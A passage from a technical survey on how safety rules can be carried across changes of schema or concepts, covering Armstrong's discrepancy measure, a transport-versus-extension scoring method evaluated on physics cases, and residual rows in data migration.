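The manager can partly recover the zone rule by using a schema finer than both the old and new ones. If this schema records cells, each cell determines a zone and an area, so both schemas map into it. With one robot and one person, the strict translation of "no robot shares a zone with a person" accepts a state only if one of them is in a1 and the other in a3, because a2 overlaps both zones, so it raises many false alarms.

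*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) uses a similar construction for probabilistic models. A relation specifies which old and new states can describe the same situation, and an underlying model assigns probabilities to the related pairs. If no assignment reproduces both models' predictions, Armstrong measures the smallest total discrepancy. Suppose the old model puts a robot in z1 with probability 0.5, while the new one puts it in a1 with probability 0.6. Since a1 lies inside z1, at least 0.1 of the probability has to move from one state to another. The discrepancy is 0.2 because it counts both the first state's loss and the second state's gain.

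Armstrong suggests this number as a measure of how severe a change of concepts is, but points out that it can be low simply because the situations in which the models disagree are unlikely. This makes it less useful for safety rules, since hazards are usually unlikely.

### Transport or extension?

When an old description fails in a new setting, we may need to adjust it or add a concept it lacks. Olivieri and Hernández (2026) call the first remedy *transport* and the second *extension* in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*. When the manager split "speed" into commanded and measured speed, a mapping could transport the old limit, but a rule about the gap between the two speeds required an extension.

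Olivieri and Hernández test a score for telling whether an adjustment is enough or a new concept is needed. They use six kinds of change in physics, with five cases of each. Three kinds need only an adjustment, such as correcting the ideal gas law at higher densities. The other three need a new concept. For example, adding two velocities of 0.6 times the speed of light gives 1.2 times the speed of light under the old law but about 0.88 times under relativity, which introduces a speed that nothing can exceed.

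The method fits one version of each candidate law to the old setting and another to the new, then compares the two where the settings overlap. The score adds this disagreement to the prediction errors, along with penalties for breaking constraints, failing to recover the old law as a limiting case, and introducing new concepts. The method selects the law with the lowest score. In one velocity case, the unchanged law scored 3.870, a flexible adjustment scored 0.771, and the relativistic law scored 0.401, even with its penalty for a new concept.

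| Score | Intended law chosen (of 30) | Right remedy chosen (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 27 | 30 |
| Prediction error in the new setting only | 27 | 27 |
| All prediction errors plus disagreement in the overlap | 27 | 30 |
| Full score without disagreement in the overlap | 29 | 29 |

The full score was no better than prediction error for finding the exact law, but it was better for judging whether a new concept was necessary. Each difference amounts to one to three of the 30 cases. The larger limitation is that every case came with three to five candidates, including the right one. A manager whose schema lacks a concept has no such list. For a safety rule, there is also no prediction error to minimise unless somebody has recorded which states led to harm.

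Wang and Buehler study extensions by comparing the old and new data. Given an old state I, a new state J and a map from old rows to their counterparts in J, the adjunction gives a comparison map ΣI → J. They call the rows of J outside its image *residual*, because migrating the old data does not account for them. In the example with the added table Battery, Σ creates a placeholder for each robot's battery, and the comparison map sends it to the real battery in that robot. A spare battery is in no robot, so it is residual. If no arrows run from the old tables to a new table, Σ leaves the new table empty and every row in it is residual.

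Wang and Buehler apply this to an AI system that revised a formula for how flexible different parts of a protein are. In the last revision, the data grew from 691 to 1,171 residues (the building blocks of a protein), so the 480 added residues were residual. The new formula also multiplied a measure of how soft the protein is at a given point by a measure of how much that point takes part in the protein's slowest collective motion. An ordinary column can't produce this product because it takes only one input, so they count the multiplication itself as a residual part of the schema.

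For a safety rule, residual rows and columns show where to look for hazards that the old schema could not express. But a wrong mapping produces them too. If the manager sends both Robot and Person to Robot, the comparison map never reaches the new Person table, so p1 looks new even though the old database already contained it.
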